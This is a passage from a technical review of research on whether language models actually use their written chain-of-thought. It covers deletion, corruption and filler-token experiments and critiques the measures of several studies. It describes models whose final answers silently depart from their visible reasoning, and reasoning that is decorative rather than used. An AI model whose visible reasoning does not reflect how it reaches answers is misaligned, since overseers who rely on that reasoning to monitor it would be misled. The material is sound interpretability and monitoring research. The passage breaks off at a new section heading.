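When there is an answer line, Garcia also recommends repeating the test at every position with the line removed. If the most sensitive position changes, the first result was due to the line. The replacement sentence also needs checking, because one that read "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." caused Qwen 2.5-7B to put a minus sign on 94 of 100 answers.

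In a set of 60 synthetic problems, the solutions define the quantities at the start and never restate the answer, so there is no answer line to copy. In the sweep, corrupting the first third of these solutions cut the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, another small model, from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third cut it only to 70%. This is much better evidence that the model used particular content, because the first third supplied the values for everything that followed.

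The answer-line problem affects only tests that leave the end of the solution in place. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's planted-error examples stop at the false equation, so copying an answer line can't explain the 25 points that GPT-4o mini lost. Garcia presents one analysis as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' method, but in Lanham and colleagues' added-mistakes test, the model wrote a new continuation after the mistake. A further experiment would be needed to show that the criticism applies to their results.

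### Did the model use the step, or did the edit mislead it?

Suppose that replacing the written total with 54 changes the answer from 28 to 27, but deleting the total leaves it at 28. The model may use the written total when it is there and recompute it when it is missing, in which case the original answer relied on that step. Alternatively, the model may have reached 28 in the original run without using the written total, and been affected only by the false one. The experiment would then have created a dependence that did not exist in the unaltered run.

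The answer 27 shows that the model used the planted total, which rules out general confusion. But a model that normally ignores a line might still use it when it contradicts the model's own calculation. Jia and Mu (2026) made a similar check on a larger scale in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They planted an error in one step, cut the rest and had the model continue. Words and numbers that appeared only in the planted text turned up more often in continuations that ended in a wrong answer than in those that silently recovered. So the wrong answers generally came with some use of the false content.

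A researcher can test whether the model already has the answer by cutting the chain just before the total and forcing an answer. If the model already gives 28, it didn't need the written total, and if corrupting the total later changes the answer, the corruption is more likely to have misled the model. Garcia forced answers while Qwen 2.5-3B was writing its own solutions. The model was right on 2% of problems after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, but 56% when it finished. Qwen 2.5-7B showed a similar climb. These models were not writing steps around an answer they already had, even though they would copy a wrong final line when they read a finished solution. A forced answer might be wrong for other reasons, so early success is more informative than early failure.

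If the model responds to the deletion by writing the total back before it halves anything, as Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out the time for the second route, it evidently works from a written total. If it writes 28 immediately, it can manage without the written total. That makes the second reading more plausible but doesn't prove it, because the model may still have read the number when it was there.

The last column of the first table tests whether a false claim hurts accuracy even beside a correct equation, as it should if false statements mislead a model in general. GPT-4o mini lost 25 points when a false result replaced the true one, but gained 2 when both were present. Gemma 3 4B lost 56 points in the first case and 7 in the second. These models apparently use whatever total the solution supplies, and prefer the true one when it supplies both. The comparison is imperfect because the false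 claims were labeled "the problem author thinks" and were sometimes absurd, such as giving three-quarters of 4,000 as −8,528.

Llama 3.1 8B fits this explanation less well, since it lost 17 points with the true equation still visible. An example from Ministral 8B shows how that can happen. The problem was to add five squats a day, and the partial solution had already reached the right answer, 45. Reading that the problem's author thought 40 + 5 = 4 led the model to reinterpret the question. It took the daily increase itself to be growing and answered 60, without using the planted 4.

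Moving the false text is another way to run the same check. Garcia put the wrong answer in a header before the question instead of at the end of the solution. Qwen 2.5-7B then gave that answer only 2% of the time, compared with 59% when it was the last line. The wrong answer had a large effect only when it appeared where the conclusion normally goes.

Jia and Mu changed a number or an operator in Gemma-2-9B's working on hard, multi-step arithmetic problems, and the model ended with a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. When they instead added or altered statements on the same kind of problem, for instance by confidently asserting a wrong answer, it ended with a wrong answer 18.6% of the time. This suggests that the model was calculating from the written numbers, because if it had simply accepted whatever it read, the confident assertion should have worked at least as well.

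If a false step leaves a model less accurate than it is with the question alone, the loss can't come only from missing information. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) tested this by placing a wrong first step where reasoning models write their own thoughts. Most models scored between 3.7% and 11.4% lower than with no first step, and they used more tokens. The false step misled these models, since they did better when they started from the question alone.

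But a model can be misled by the false version of a step and still rely on the true one. In Garcia's synthetic problems, Phi-3-mini was right 23% of the time with the question alone, 80% with the full solution, and 3% with the first third of the solution corrupted. The solution helped, since accuracy rose from 23% to 80%, and the false values did additional harm, since accuracy with them fell below 23%. Comparing the corrupted run only with the unaltered one combines these two effects. A question-only run separates them roughly, and a run with just the tested step deleted would separate them more precisely.

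### Who wrote the false step

A model may also follow a false step because it treats the step as someone else's instruction. In the replies that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal print, the models refer to "the partial solution", so they evidently treated it as text the user had supplied. A model may carry 54 forward out of deference to the user, even though it would have flagged the same slip in its own working, and the corruption effect would then partly measure that deference.

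Garcia tested whether a model treats its own reasoning differently from solutions it had not written. Qwen 2.5-3B attempted 300 problems, and Garcia kept its reasoning from the 147 it got right. When that reasoning ended with a wrong answer line, the model gave the wrong answer 69% of the time, about the same as the 63% for solutions it had not written. Copying the final line therefore doesn't depend on who wrote the reasoning before it. However, the model read its old reasoning in a new prompt, so this was not the same as editing a chain while the model was producing it.

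Jia and Mu did have the model continue its own chain from the planted error, and on GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B reached a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases, whereas Gemma 3 4B lost 56 points in Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiment. Differences in model size and in how each team presented the error may each explain part of this gap. Jia and Mu also used only problems that the model had already solved, which made recovery easier.

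Jia and Mu's main result is that follow-through rises with difficulty, from 3.9% on GSM8K to 64.5% on the hard arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar rise, from about 12% to about 78%. The size of the planted error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number, doubling it, or doubling it and adding 3 gave results within 4 percentage points of one another on the same task. They conclude that written reasoning is decorative on easy problems and starts to constrain the answer as problems approach the limit of the model's ability.

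The rise has another possible cause, as the toy calculation showed. On a harder problem, a model is less likely to notice an error and less able to replace the false value, so follow-through would increase even if the model used its written steps equally often on easy and hard problems. Deleting the same steps would help distinguish the explanations. If the deletion effect stayed near zero on the hard arithmetic, the model could work out the values without the written steps, and its failure to correct false ones would suggest poor checking. If the deletion effect rose along with follow-through, the model would need the written values to solve those problems, as Jia and Mu's conclusion requires.

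## When deletion changes the answer and corruption does not

A model might stop reaching 28 when a researcher deletes "42 + 14 = 56", but still reach 28 when the line reads "42 + 14 = 54". Direct comparisons rarely produce this pattern. The closest case so far is from Tutek and colleagues, who usually changed more answers by unlearning a step than by inserting a mistake.

One explanation is that the model needs the extra computation the step's tokens allow but does not use their content. The pattern also arises if the model reads the false total and corrects it, or if the false line still contains most of what the model needs. In the last two cases, the answer may rely heavily on the step.

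### Repair in three-digit addition

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied repair in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to add two three-digit numbers, which it might be able to do without writing anything down. The researchers built 256 chains with the same wording and different numbers. For 111 + 435, the working was "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546", followed by "So the sum is 546".

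The first experiment tested how changing one number affected the next number the model produced. For example, if the second 511 becomes 611, a model that uses it should write 641. The model followed the change in 39.3% of edits, averaged over five kinds of step. When the model only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the changed number about half the time.

Kang and colleagues conclude that in at least half of those copying runs, the model had already determined its answer independently of the chain. The result does not quite show this, because the chain still contained "541 + 5" and the model could have reached 546 by redoing that addition.

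They then let the model continue freely after an edit at each of 12 positions in every problem. Two people labelled 60 of the continuations, all from five problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072.

| What the model did | Example | Labelled by hand (%) | Labelled by Claude (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction: acknowledged the error and fixed it | "112 + 100 = 812? Wait, 112 + 100 = 212" | 73.3 | 66.6 |
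| Recovery: added a step that made the error harmless | 252 + 175 becomes 252 + 500 − 325 | 10.0 | 15.7 |
| Override: reasoned with the error but gave the right answer | The working reaches 601, but the stated sum is 901 | 13.3 | 6.0 |
| Follow-through: carried the error to the final answer | 252 + 175 comes out as 827 | 3.3 | 11.7 |

The model reached the right sum in 58 of the 60 hand-labelled runs. It had to read a corrupted number to correct it, but someone who recorded only final answers would have found almost no effect of corruption and might have concluded that the model didn't use its written steps. Kang and colleagues criticize the added-mistakes measure of Lanham and colleagues for this reason. They regard both correction and follow-through as signs that the model is reasoning with the text, but only follow-through changes the answer.

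They also acknowledge that correction is ambiguous, because the model may detect the error by redoing the sum or because the false number conflicts with an answer it has already worked out internally. They treat recovery and override as justifications of an answer the model already had. That is plausible for the override example, since nothing in the working leads from 601 to 901. It is less clear for the recovery example, because 500 − 325 is 175, so the model could have found the −325 from the number in the question without knowing the total.

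### Edits that change how the model works

If a model checks its text for errors, it may treat an edited number differently from an unedited one. The corruption test would then measure the model's reaction to the edit itself. Kang and colleagues looked for such a reaction at the step "511 + 30 = 541".

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and a false number in the text affects the processing from the first layer on. The team instead replaced the model's internal signals for the number with those for a false one, at one layer at a time. Replacements between layers 5 and 19 usually led the model to write the sum that the false number implied. After replacements at earlier or later layers, the model mostly wrote the original sum. The team suggests that the early layers check the number against the rest of the chain, so an edit in the middle layers comes after that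 check, while an edit near the last layer comes too late to affect the result.

In the last experiment, the team recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 other addition problems and imposed them on the edited runs. Follow-through rose from 21.1% to 73.3% with patterns from unedited problems, but was 14.7% with patterns from edited ones. Imposing a pattern from another problem therefore raised follow-through only when the pattern came from a run in which nothing looked wrong.

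The table combines these results with some from the paper's appendix. All concern the same step, and each measures how often the next sum followed the false number.

| Edit | Follow-through (%) |
|---|---|
| First copy of 511 changed | 9.4 |
| Second copy changed, with attention from edited runs | 14.7 |
| Second copy changed | 21.1 |
| Second copy changed, with a "doubt" signal subtracted | 56.6 |
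| Second copy and both earlier mentions of "111 + 400" changed | 58.8 |
| Second copy changed, with attention from unedited runs | 73.3 |
| Both copies of 511 changed | 100.0 |

Depending on the edit, the written number seems either to have almost no effect on the answer or to determine it completely. The last row is the most surprising. Changing both copies gives the false equation "111 + 400 = 611", yet the model used 611 every time. In the other rows, the disagreement between the two copies seems to have mattered more than the bad arithmetic.

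The "doubt" signal is a direction in the model's activations that other researchers had linked to backtracking. Subtracting it raised follow-through, adding it lowered follow-through, and subtracting random directions of similar size made no meaningful difference. However, the signal was no stronger on average at edited numbers than at unedited ones, so the team considers the result inconclusive about how the model marks a suspect number.

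The attention result did not hold at every step. When the model only had to copy the sum, imposing either kind of pattern lowered follow-through, possibly because the procedure damages the model's normal processing. In other setups, including one with a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek R1, the model followed through nearly always or nearly never at most steps. The team also did not test deletion, so the study explains how corruption can have a small effect but does not show that deletion would have had a larger effect. For the step in the table, though, the most natural reading is that GPT-OSS-20B normally uses the written number and relies on it less when it conflicts with other text.

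### Repair after the reasoning has ended

A model can also leave an error uncorrected throughout its reasoning and still give the right answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the opening of a chain of reasoning with a mistake in its first calculation. They placed this opening at the start of a reasoning model's thinking, let the model continue, and graded the conclusion of the thinking separately from the final answer.

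In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted text gave 3 + 4 as 6, and the model continued from that error in its thinking and concluded $20. In its final answer, the model wrote out the whole calculation again with 3 + 4 = 7 and got the correct $18, without mentioning the discrepancy.

The table shows how often wrong thinking and a right answer occurred together on GSM8K. The three R1 models are smaller models distilled from DeepSeek R1.

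| Model | Standard test (%) | Thinking ended right after the error (%) | Question hidden (%) | Answer begins "Based on my thinking above" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 80.5 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| R1-8B | 55.1 | 67.3 | 41.4 | 31.6 |
| R1-14B | 77.4 | 77.6 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
| R1-32B | 74.0 | 80.1 | 66.8 | 62.6 |

Qwen3-4B's first figure is low partly because the model recovered within its thinking in another 42.7% of cases, whereas the R1 models did so less than 6% of the time.

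Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction and attribute it to an internal ability to detect errors. A simpler possibility is that the model solves the problem again when it explains its answer. The researchers tried to rule this out by hiding the question when the model wrote its final answer. The R1 models still gave the right answer in 41% to 67% of cases, so they can't have been solving the problem again from the question. But they could have solved it again from the corrupted reasoning, which in the printed example still includes the 16 eggs, the three for breakfast, the four for muffins and the $2 price.

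The models had not simply memorized the answers either, since the effect persisted on newly written problems in 49% to 72% of cases. But that check included the question. When the question was hidden, a model might still have recognized a well-known GSM8K problem from the reasoning.

The same models seldom corrected their own mistakes. When the thinking in an unedited GSM8K run reached a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right only about 5% to 11% of the time. The difference makes sense because the planted errors were slips in arithmetic the models could easily do, while their own errors tended to come on problems they found hard. A corruption test that uses obvious slips will therefore tend to show smaller effects than one that uses the kinds of mistakes the model makes itself.

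### What a false step still supplies

The trials with the question hidden also show how a model can rely on a step whose corruption has no effect. The final answer had to come from the numbers in the chain, unless the model recognized the problem. Yet the false result, 3 + 4 = 6, often left that answer unchanged. Also deleting the whole chain would have left the model with nothing to work from.

In the button problem, "42 + 14 = 54" likewise keeps everything except the correct total. Editing each part of the line separately can show which parts the model needs.

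| The step after the edit | What the edit takes away |
|---|---|
| 42 + 14 = 54 | The correct total |
| 42 + 14 = … | The correct total, with nothing false in its place |
| The total is 54 | The correct total and the sum that would expose the error |
| 42 + 12 = 54 | The correct total and one of the numbers, though the sum is now valid |
| No step | Everything |

If only the last edit changes the answer, the model probably needs the operation or the numbers and can work out the total from them. If "The total is 54" leads to the answer 27 but "42 + 14 = 54" does not, seeing "42 + 14" allowed the model to correct the error.

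A training experiment suggests that a reasoning chain can contain false content and still keep much of its value. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long chains in which another model had correctly solved mathematics problems. They altered the chains in various ways, trained a separate copy of the model on each version, and tested the copies on four mathematics benchmarks.

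| Training chains | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Intact and correct | 66.3 |
| Chains that reached wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits randomized | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0 |
| All digits randomized | 2.7 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
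| 67% of steps replaced with steps from other problems | 52.0 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

Randomizing 70% of the digits lowered accuracy by 4.3 points compared with intact chains, while deleting 67% of the steps lowered it by 12.8 points and removed all the benefit of training. Each step is a long passage that ends where the reasoning changes course, not a single sentence. Deletion also shortened the chains, and the trained models then wrote shorter responses, which may have lowered their accuracy. But replacing steps with steps from other problems generally preserved the length and did at least as much harm. Shuffling the steps kept all of them but still removed nearly all the benefit, so their order mattered too.

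The paper's subtitle overstates the case for structure over content as what matters, because randomizing every digit left the model far worse than no training at all. Small differences in the table also mean little, since removing 20%, 50% and 100% of phrases such as "wait" gave scores of 62.3%, 65.9% and 63.0%, with no consistent trend.

These results concern what a model learns from examples, not whether it uses a particular step while answering. Random errors across thousands of chains don't lead to any one wrong answer, so the model can still learn the method the chains share. But a false total of 54 planted in a single chain leads to a specific wrong answer, 27. A model trained successfully on chains full of false numbers might therefore still follow a false number in its own chain.

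### Room to compute

Deleting a reasoning step removes both its content and the computation the model performs at its tokens. Replacing it with a false step of the same length still leaves the model as many tokens at which to compute. If the model used the step only for that computation, deleting it would change the answer but corrupting it would not.

Lanham and colleagues (2023) found no benefit from replacing a chain of thought with dots. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that such filler could match chain-of-thought reasoning on certain tasks. According to *Reading Between the Dots*, this required training small models for the purpose on specially designed examples. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly, but Pfau and colleagues warned against assuming the same of larger models.

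Later models did benefit from filler tokens. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, with smaller models tending to gain most. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) required models to answer competition mathematics problems immediately. Counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.0%. Repeating the problem five times instead raised it to 51.2%.

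Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on arithmetic expressions and four-digit multiplication, with about 100 tokens of counting as filler. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic, without → with filler (%) | Multiplication, without → with filler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
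| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 → 22.8 | 92.0 → 95.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |

The gains depend on the task as well as the model. GPT-5.5, which is not in the table, got 99.8% of the arithmetic problems right without filler, so filler could barely raise its score.

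In some cases the model clearly computes during the filler. *Reading Between the Dots* reports that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%. The team could decode intermediate values from the model's internal signals at the dots. To test whether the answer depended on those signals, they copied them from one problem into a run on a matching problem with a different intermediate value. This changed the answer in 34.7% of 409 pairs. The model gave the other problem's answer in only 6.4% of pairs, but that answer typically rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible outputs.

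Filler can also help when the model can't use it to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, including the question, and Qwen3-235B still gained on one version of the multiplication task. They suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention, or the positions of later tokens.

Lost room to compute explains the effect of a long deletion better than that of a short one. Most of these gains came from dozens or hundreds of extra tokens in models that had no written reasoning. The line "42 + 14 = 56" is only a few tokens long, and under free continuation the model can write more text to replace it. When Nikankin and colleagues edited single steps in long chains, neither filler nor deletion usually made a difference.

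Replacing the deleted step with filler of the same length is still the obvious control. If the filler restores the original answer, the model did not need the step's content, but if it doesn't, the filler itself may have hurt the model's performance. In Greenblatt's arithmetic test, counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%. Baherwani and colleagues found that lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from about 90% to almost zero, as the model abandoned the short answer format. A researcher should therefore try several kinds of filler and first check how each affects the model on the question alone.

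### Testing a null corruption result

If corrupting a step leaves the answer unchanged, the model may not have used the step, or it may have used it and repaired the error. Three further tests can help distinguish these possibilities.

The error in "42 + 14 = 54" is easy to catch because the sum is wrong. A subtler version also changes the previous line to "14 × 3 = 40", so that the total can read "40 + 14 = 54", which is correct arithmetic. Every other mention of the total has to change as well, since Kang and colleagues got 21.1% follow-through from changing one copy of a number and 100% from changing both. If the model now answers 27, the earlier null result does not show that it ignored written numbers. But each additional change makes the result less specific to the original step. Here the model might recompute 54 from the false 40 without reading the written total.

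If the model answers 28 when it continues freely but 27 when forced to answer at once, it was using the false total and repaired the error in writing. The forced answer must contain only the number. Phan and colleagues ended the thinking immediately after the planted error, but the models recovered in 67% to 81% of GSM8K cases because they could redo the calculation in their replies. Even when a model gives only a number, it may have corrected the error internally. In the first experiment by Kang and colleagues, the model had no space to write a correction before the next number, and it still often gave the original one.

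A researcher with access to the weights can replace the model's internal signals for the total at a later layer, after the early layers have processed the true text. If this produces 27 when a change to the text did not, the model probably uses the written total unless it looks wrong. The researcher has to try many layers, because the range from 5 to 19 comes from one model and one step, and an edit that is too late will have no effect even if the model uses the number. Kang and colleagues note that editing internal signals can activate a pathway the model does not ordinarily use, so the edit could also produce 27 even if the model does not normally rely on the written total.

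Researchers may also be able to weaken the model's tendency to repair errors, so that planted errors do more damage. Phan and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's internal signals in runs with hidden self-correction and in ordinary correct runs. With errors planted in its GSM8K reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% when they added this difference to its signals, and fell to just above 50% when they subtracted it. Subtracting the difference also lowered accuracy on some unedited benchmarks, so researchers who use this method need to measure its effect on intact chains too.

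## When neither edit changes the answer

A model may answer 28 in the button problem whether a researcher deletes the total of 56 or replaces it with 54. Both edits leave the rest of the chain in place, and if that text supplies the same information, neither edit can change the answer. The second null result therefore adds less evidence than the first that the model did not use the total.

### Two routes to one answer

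Suppose the chain reads "14 × 3 = 42; 42 + 14 = 56; check: he has four times 14, and 4 × 14 = 56", and a model must then answer at once. One possible model takes the total from the text and answers 28 as long as either the sum or the check gives the total correctly. If the two conflict, it uses the one whose arithmetic is right, and if both totals are missing, it can't compute the total itself. Another possible model uses neither line and gets its answer from the question.

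| Edit | Model that uses either line | Model that uses neither line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 28 |
| Sum deleted | 28 | 28 |
| Check deleted | 28 | 28 |
| Total in the sum changed to 54 | 28 | 28 |
| Total in the check changed to 54 | 28 | 28 |
| Both lines deleted | Wrong | 28 |
| Both totals changed to 54 | 27 | 28 |

Editing one line at a time never separates the two models, however many runs the researcher makes. Editing both lines separates them immediately.

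This matters because long chains contain many restatements and checks. Nikankin and colleagues tried four kinds of single-step edit, and the answer usually stayed correct. One edit averaged the step's internal signals across copies inserted at random points in ten other chains, which removes whatever the step had drawn from its own chain. None of the edits introduced a false statement, so the result doesn't cover corruption.

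Other figures from the same paper suggest that the reasoning was redundant rather than unused. After the team removed every sentence that gave away the answer, forced answers were no longer reliably correct on 29% to 67% of the problems, depending on the model and problem set. Many of those sentences simply stated the answer, so the models may only have been copying it. Even so, the models were evidently using the text in a way that no single deletion had revealed.

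### Step necessity in 16 models

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty tested models from several companies by removing one sentence at a time. They used up to six tasks, including GSM8K and SST-2, a set of film reviews that the model has to label positive or negative. The model first wrote its reasoning, and a script split it into sentences. The team then gave the model the reasoning without one of the sentences and asked for the answer again. In a separate test, they gave it only that one sentence. They defined two measures:

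- **Necessity** is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer.
- **Sufficiency** is the share of sentences that lead to the original answer when the model sees no other reasoning.

The table shows eight of the 16 models.

| Model | Math: necessity (%) | Math: sufficiency (%) | Reviews: necessity (%) | Reviews: sufficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 92.5 | 6.7 | 35.6 | 40.0 |
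| o4-mini | 87.5 | 1.7 | 88.3 | 1.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 28.4 | 70.5 | 37.1 | 60.7 |
| Grok-4 reasoning | 15.7 | 83.1 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8 | 88.7 | 14.8 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.6 | 93.4 | 10.8 | 96.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 | 16.5 | 79.5 |

Basu and Chakraborty sort these results into three kinds. They call reasoning genuine if it raises accuracy by more than 20 points and has a necessity above 20%, scaffolding if it raises accuracy that much but has low necessity, and decorative if both the accuracy gain and the necessity are low. Their clearest case of scaffolding is Kimi-K2.5 on math, where reasoning raised accuracy from 2% to 96% but removing a sentence changed the answer only 1.4% of the time. They attribute the high necessity of o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

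### Failed replies

Necessity goes up whenever the new reply doesn't match the original answer, even if the reply is blank or the scoring script misreads it. The paper reports one such misreading, which the team found and fixed. On a news-sorting task, the script looked for the category "world" first and found the word in passing remarks. After the correction, Claude Opus's necessity on that task fell from 73% to 3.5%, and its accuracy rose from 27% to 86%.

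Some of the remaining figures seem to have the same kind of problem. The sufficiency prompt for film reviews contains the whole review as well as the one sentence of reasoning. A model that guessed between positive and negative would match its original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched it 1.6% of the time. If its replies were readable, it must have reversed its verdict on almost every review. It is much more likely that the replies were blank or unreadable. A limit on reply length may be the cause, since o4-mini's hidden reasoning counts toward such a limit and can use it up before the answer begins.

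If replies failed in the sufficiency test, they may have failed in the necessity test too. That would explain why removing a sentence appeared to change o4-mini's verdict on a review 88.3% of the time. Shuffling the sentences without removing any changed it 91% of the time. The two DeepSeek-R1 models, which the paper presents as genuine reasoners, also did worse than guessing on review sufficiency, at 40.0% and 44.3%.

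The accuracy gains are suspect for the same reason. When Basu and Chakraborty told Kimi-K2.5 to answer without reasoning, it scored 0% on the reviews with each of three differently worded prompts. They conclude that the model can't answer without reasoning. But guessing would be right about half the time, so a score of zero suggests that the script found no usable answers. If the same thing happened on math, part of Kimi's 94-point gain came from giving replies the script could read.

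The low necessity figures are more reliable because, if the original answer was readable, a failed reply can only raise necessity. Anyone repeating the experiment should count failed replies separately and report how often the answer changes when the model gets its full reasoning back unaltered.

### Does low necessity make reasoning decorative?

Basu and Chakraborty recognize that redundant reasoning could look decorative, and they try to rule this out mathematically. Suppose a model has k independent routes to the answer, and each is enough by itself. Removing one step can break at most one route, or 1/k of them. They therefore give the bound

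necessity ≤ 1/k, so k ≤ 1/necessity

GPT-5.4's necessity on film reviews was 0.1%. The paper argues that if redundancy explained this result, the model would need at least 1,000 (1/0.001) separate routes to decide whether a review is positive. That is absurd, so the paper concludes that redundancy can't explain the result.

The inference reverses the inequality. The bound allows at most 1,000 routes, so the model could have only two. In the example with the sum and the check, necessity is zero with only two routes, because breaking one always leaves the other. The argument requires necessity to equal 1/k. That could happen if the model chose one route at random in each run and could not switch when that route was broken, but then the other routes would not be backups.

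A little redundancy is enough to cause this. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.4 wrote five sentences about the review "very, very slow", noting among other things that "slow" points to a flaw, that the tone is critical and that the writer is dissatisfied. Each sentence on its own led to "negative", and removing any one of them didn't change the answer. The paper classes this reasoning as decorative, but a model that read all five sentences and relied on them would give the same result.

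Two features of the tests also make low necessity likely. The model still has the question, so it can solve the problem again. The math prompt also calls for a final numerical answer, so unless the team removed that line, most of the shortened chains still contained an answer the model could copy, as small models did in Garcia's experiments.

An experiment with made-up tasks supports this reading. For three models that the paper classes as decorative, necessity was 28% to 35% when reviews contained opposing signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, and 3% to 18% when a review contained one telling word. Basu and Chakraborty take this to mean that conflicting signals elicit genuine reasoning. It might instead mean that the sentences about a mixed review contain different information, so the others can't replace a missing one.

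Kimi's 1.4% on math implies that it could nearly always reach the same answer without any one sentence of its reasoning. Calling the reasoning decorative would require evidence that Kimi could do as well with no reasoning at all, and the reported accuracy gain, if real, suggests that it could not.

### The True Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues explain in a blog post about their research that a step can contribute to an answer in two ways. An "and" step works together with the steps before it, so damaging it changes the answer. An "or" step, such as a check or an alternative solution, is enough to give the answer even if the earlier steps fail. Damaging an "or" step doesn't change the answer while the earlier steps are intact, so a test of necessity wrongly suggests that the model didn't use it.

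Their paper, *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), therefore tests every step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with them altered. To alter a step, the team adds or subtracts 1, 2 or 3 from its numbers. If the step under test has no numbers, they delete it, so the score mixes corruption with deletion. Each time, they cut the chain after the step, force an answer and record the probability of y, the answer the model gave after its full chain. The two effects are

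E₁ = P(y | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y | earlier steps intact, step altered)

E₀ = P(y | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(y | earlier steps altered, step altered)

and the True Thinking Score (TTS) is the average of their sizes:

TTS = ½ (|E₁| + |E₀|)

The absolute values mean that a step counts as influential whether it helps or hurts.

In the button example, suppose the model that uses either line gives 28 a probability of 0.98 if the reasoning contains at least one correct total and 0.02 otherwise.

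| Line tested | Model | E₁ | E₀ | TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check (4 × 14 = 56) | Uses either line | 0 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Sum (42 + 14 = 56) | Uses either line | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Either | Uses neither line | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Altering the check has no effect while the sum is correct, so E₁ is zero for both models. When the sum has been altered, the check is the only source of the right total, and E₀ is 0.96 for the model that uses the check. The second test detects a dependence that an ordinary corruption test would miss.

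In the table, the sum scores twice as high as the check, even though the model treats the two lines as interchangeable. The chain stops after the line under test, so the check has not yet appeared when the sum is tested. The score therefore accounts for earlier copies of a step's content but not for later ones. Averaging E₀ and E₁ also hides how much each contributes, since a score of 0.48 could equally come from an "and" step with a large E₁ and no E₀. Reporting E₀ and E₁ separately would avoid this.

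On MATH, a set of competition problems, many steps had almost no measured influence. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. Nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, which had the highest average score. Calculations made up the largest group of low-scoring steps. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 had an average score of about 0.03 on problems from the AIME competition, and only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3.

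The team also removed steps in groups. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains on MATH preserved most of the model's accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. The scores therefore help find text that a model can do without. But the remaining half may have repeated the deleted steps, so the model could still have used those steps in its original run.

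They then trained a smaller Nemotron model on chains shortened in this way. Its reasoning on MATH fell by one-third, from 732 tokens to 488, with no loss of accuracy. The paper mistakenly reports this as a 66% reduction.

A score near zero in both tests is better evidence that the model doesn't use its written reasoning than a score near zero in only one. But both tests leave the question intact, so a model that normally reads a total from the text might instead recompute it from the question in all four conditions and score zero. Earlier steps written entirely in words also stay intact, because the team alters only numbers.

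The evidence is stronger for some of the checks that reasoning models write after words such as "wait". About 12% of these checks in one small model and 21% in another scored below 0.005. Zhao and colleagues report that altering the numbers before such checks turned correct answers into wrong ones, even when the unaltered check contained enough information to give the right answer. Neither redundancy nor recomputation explains this, because a model that was using the check, or solving the problem again from the question, should have stayed correct.

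Some of the ignored checks could still help the models. Zhao and colleagues took the average difference in internal signals between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the model's signals at the ignored checks. At best, this led the model to the right answer in about 51% of the cases where it had ignored a correct check.

### Swapping in text from other problems

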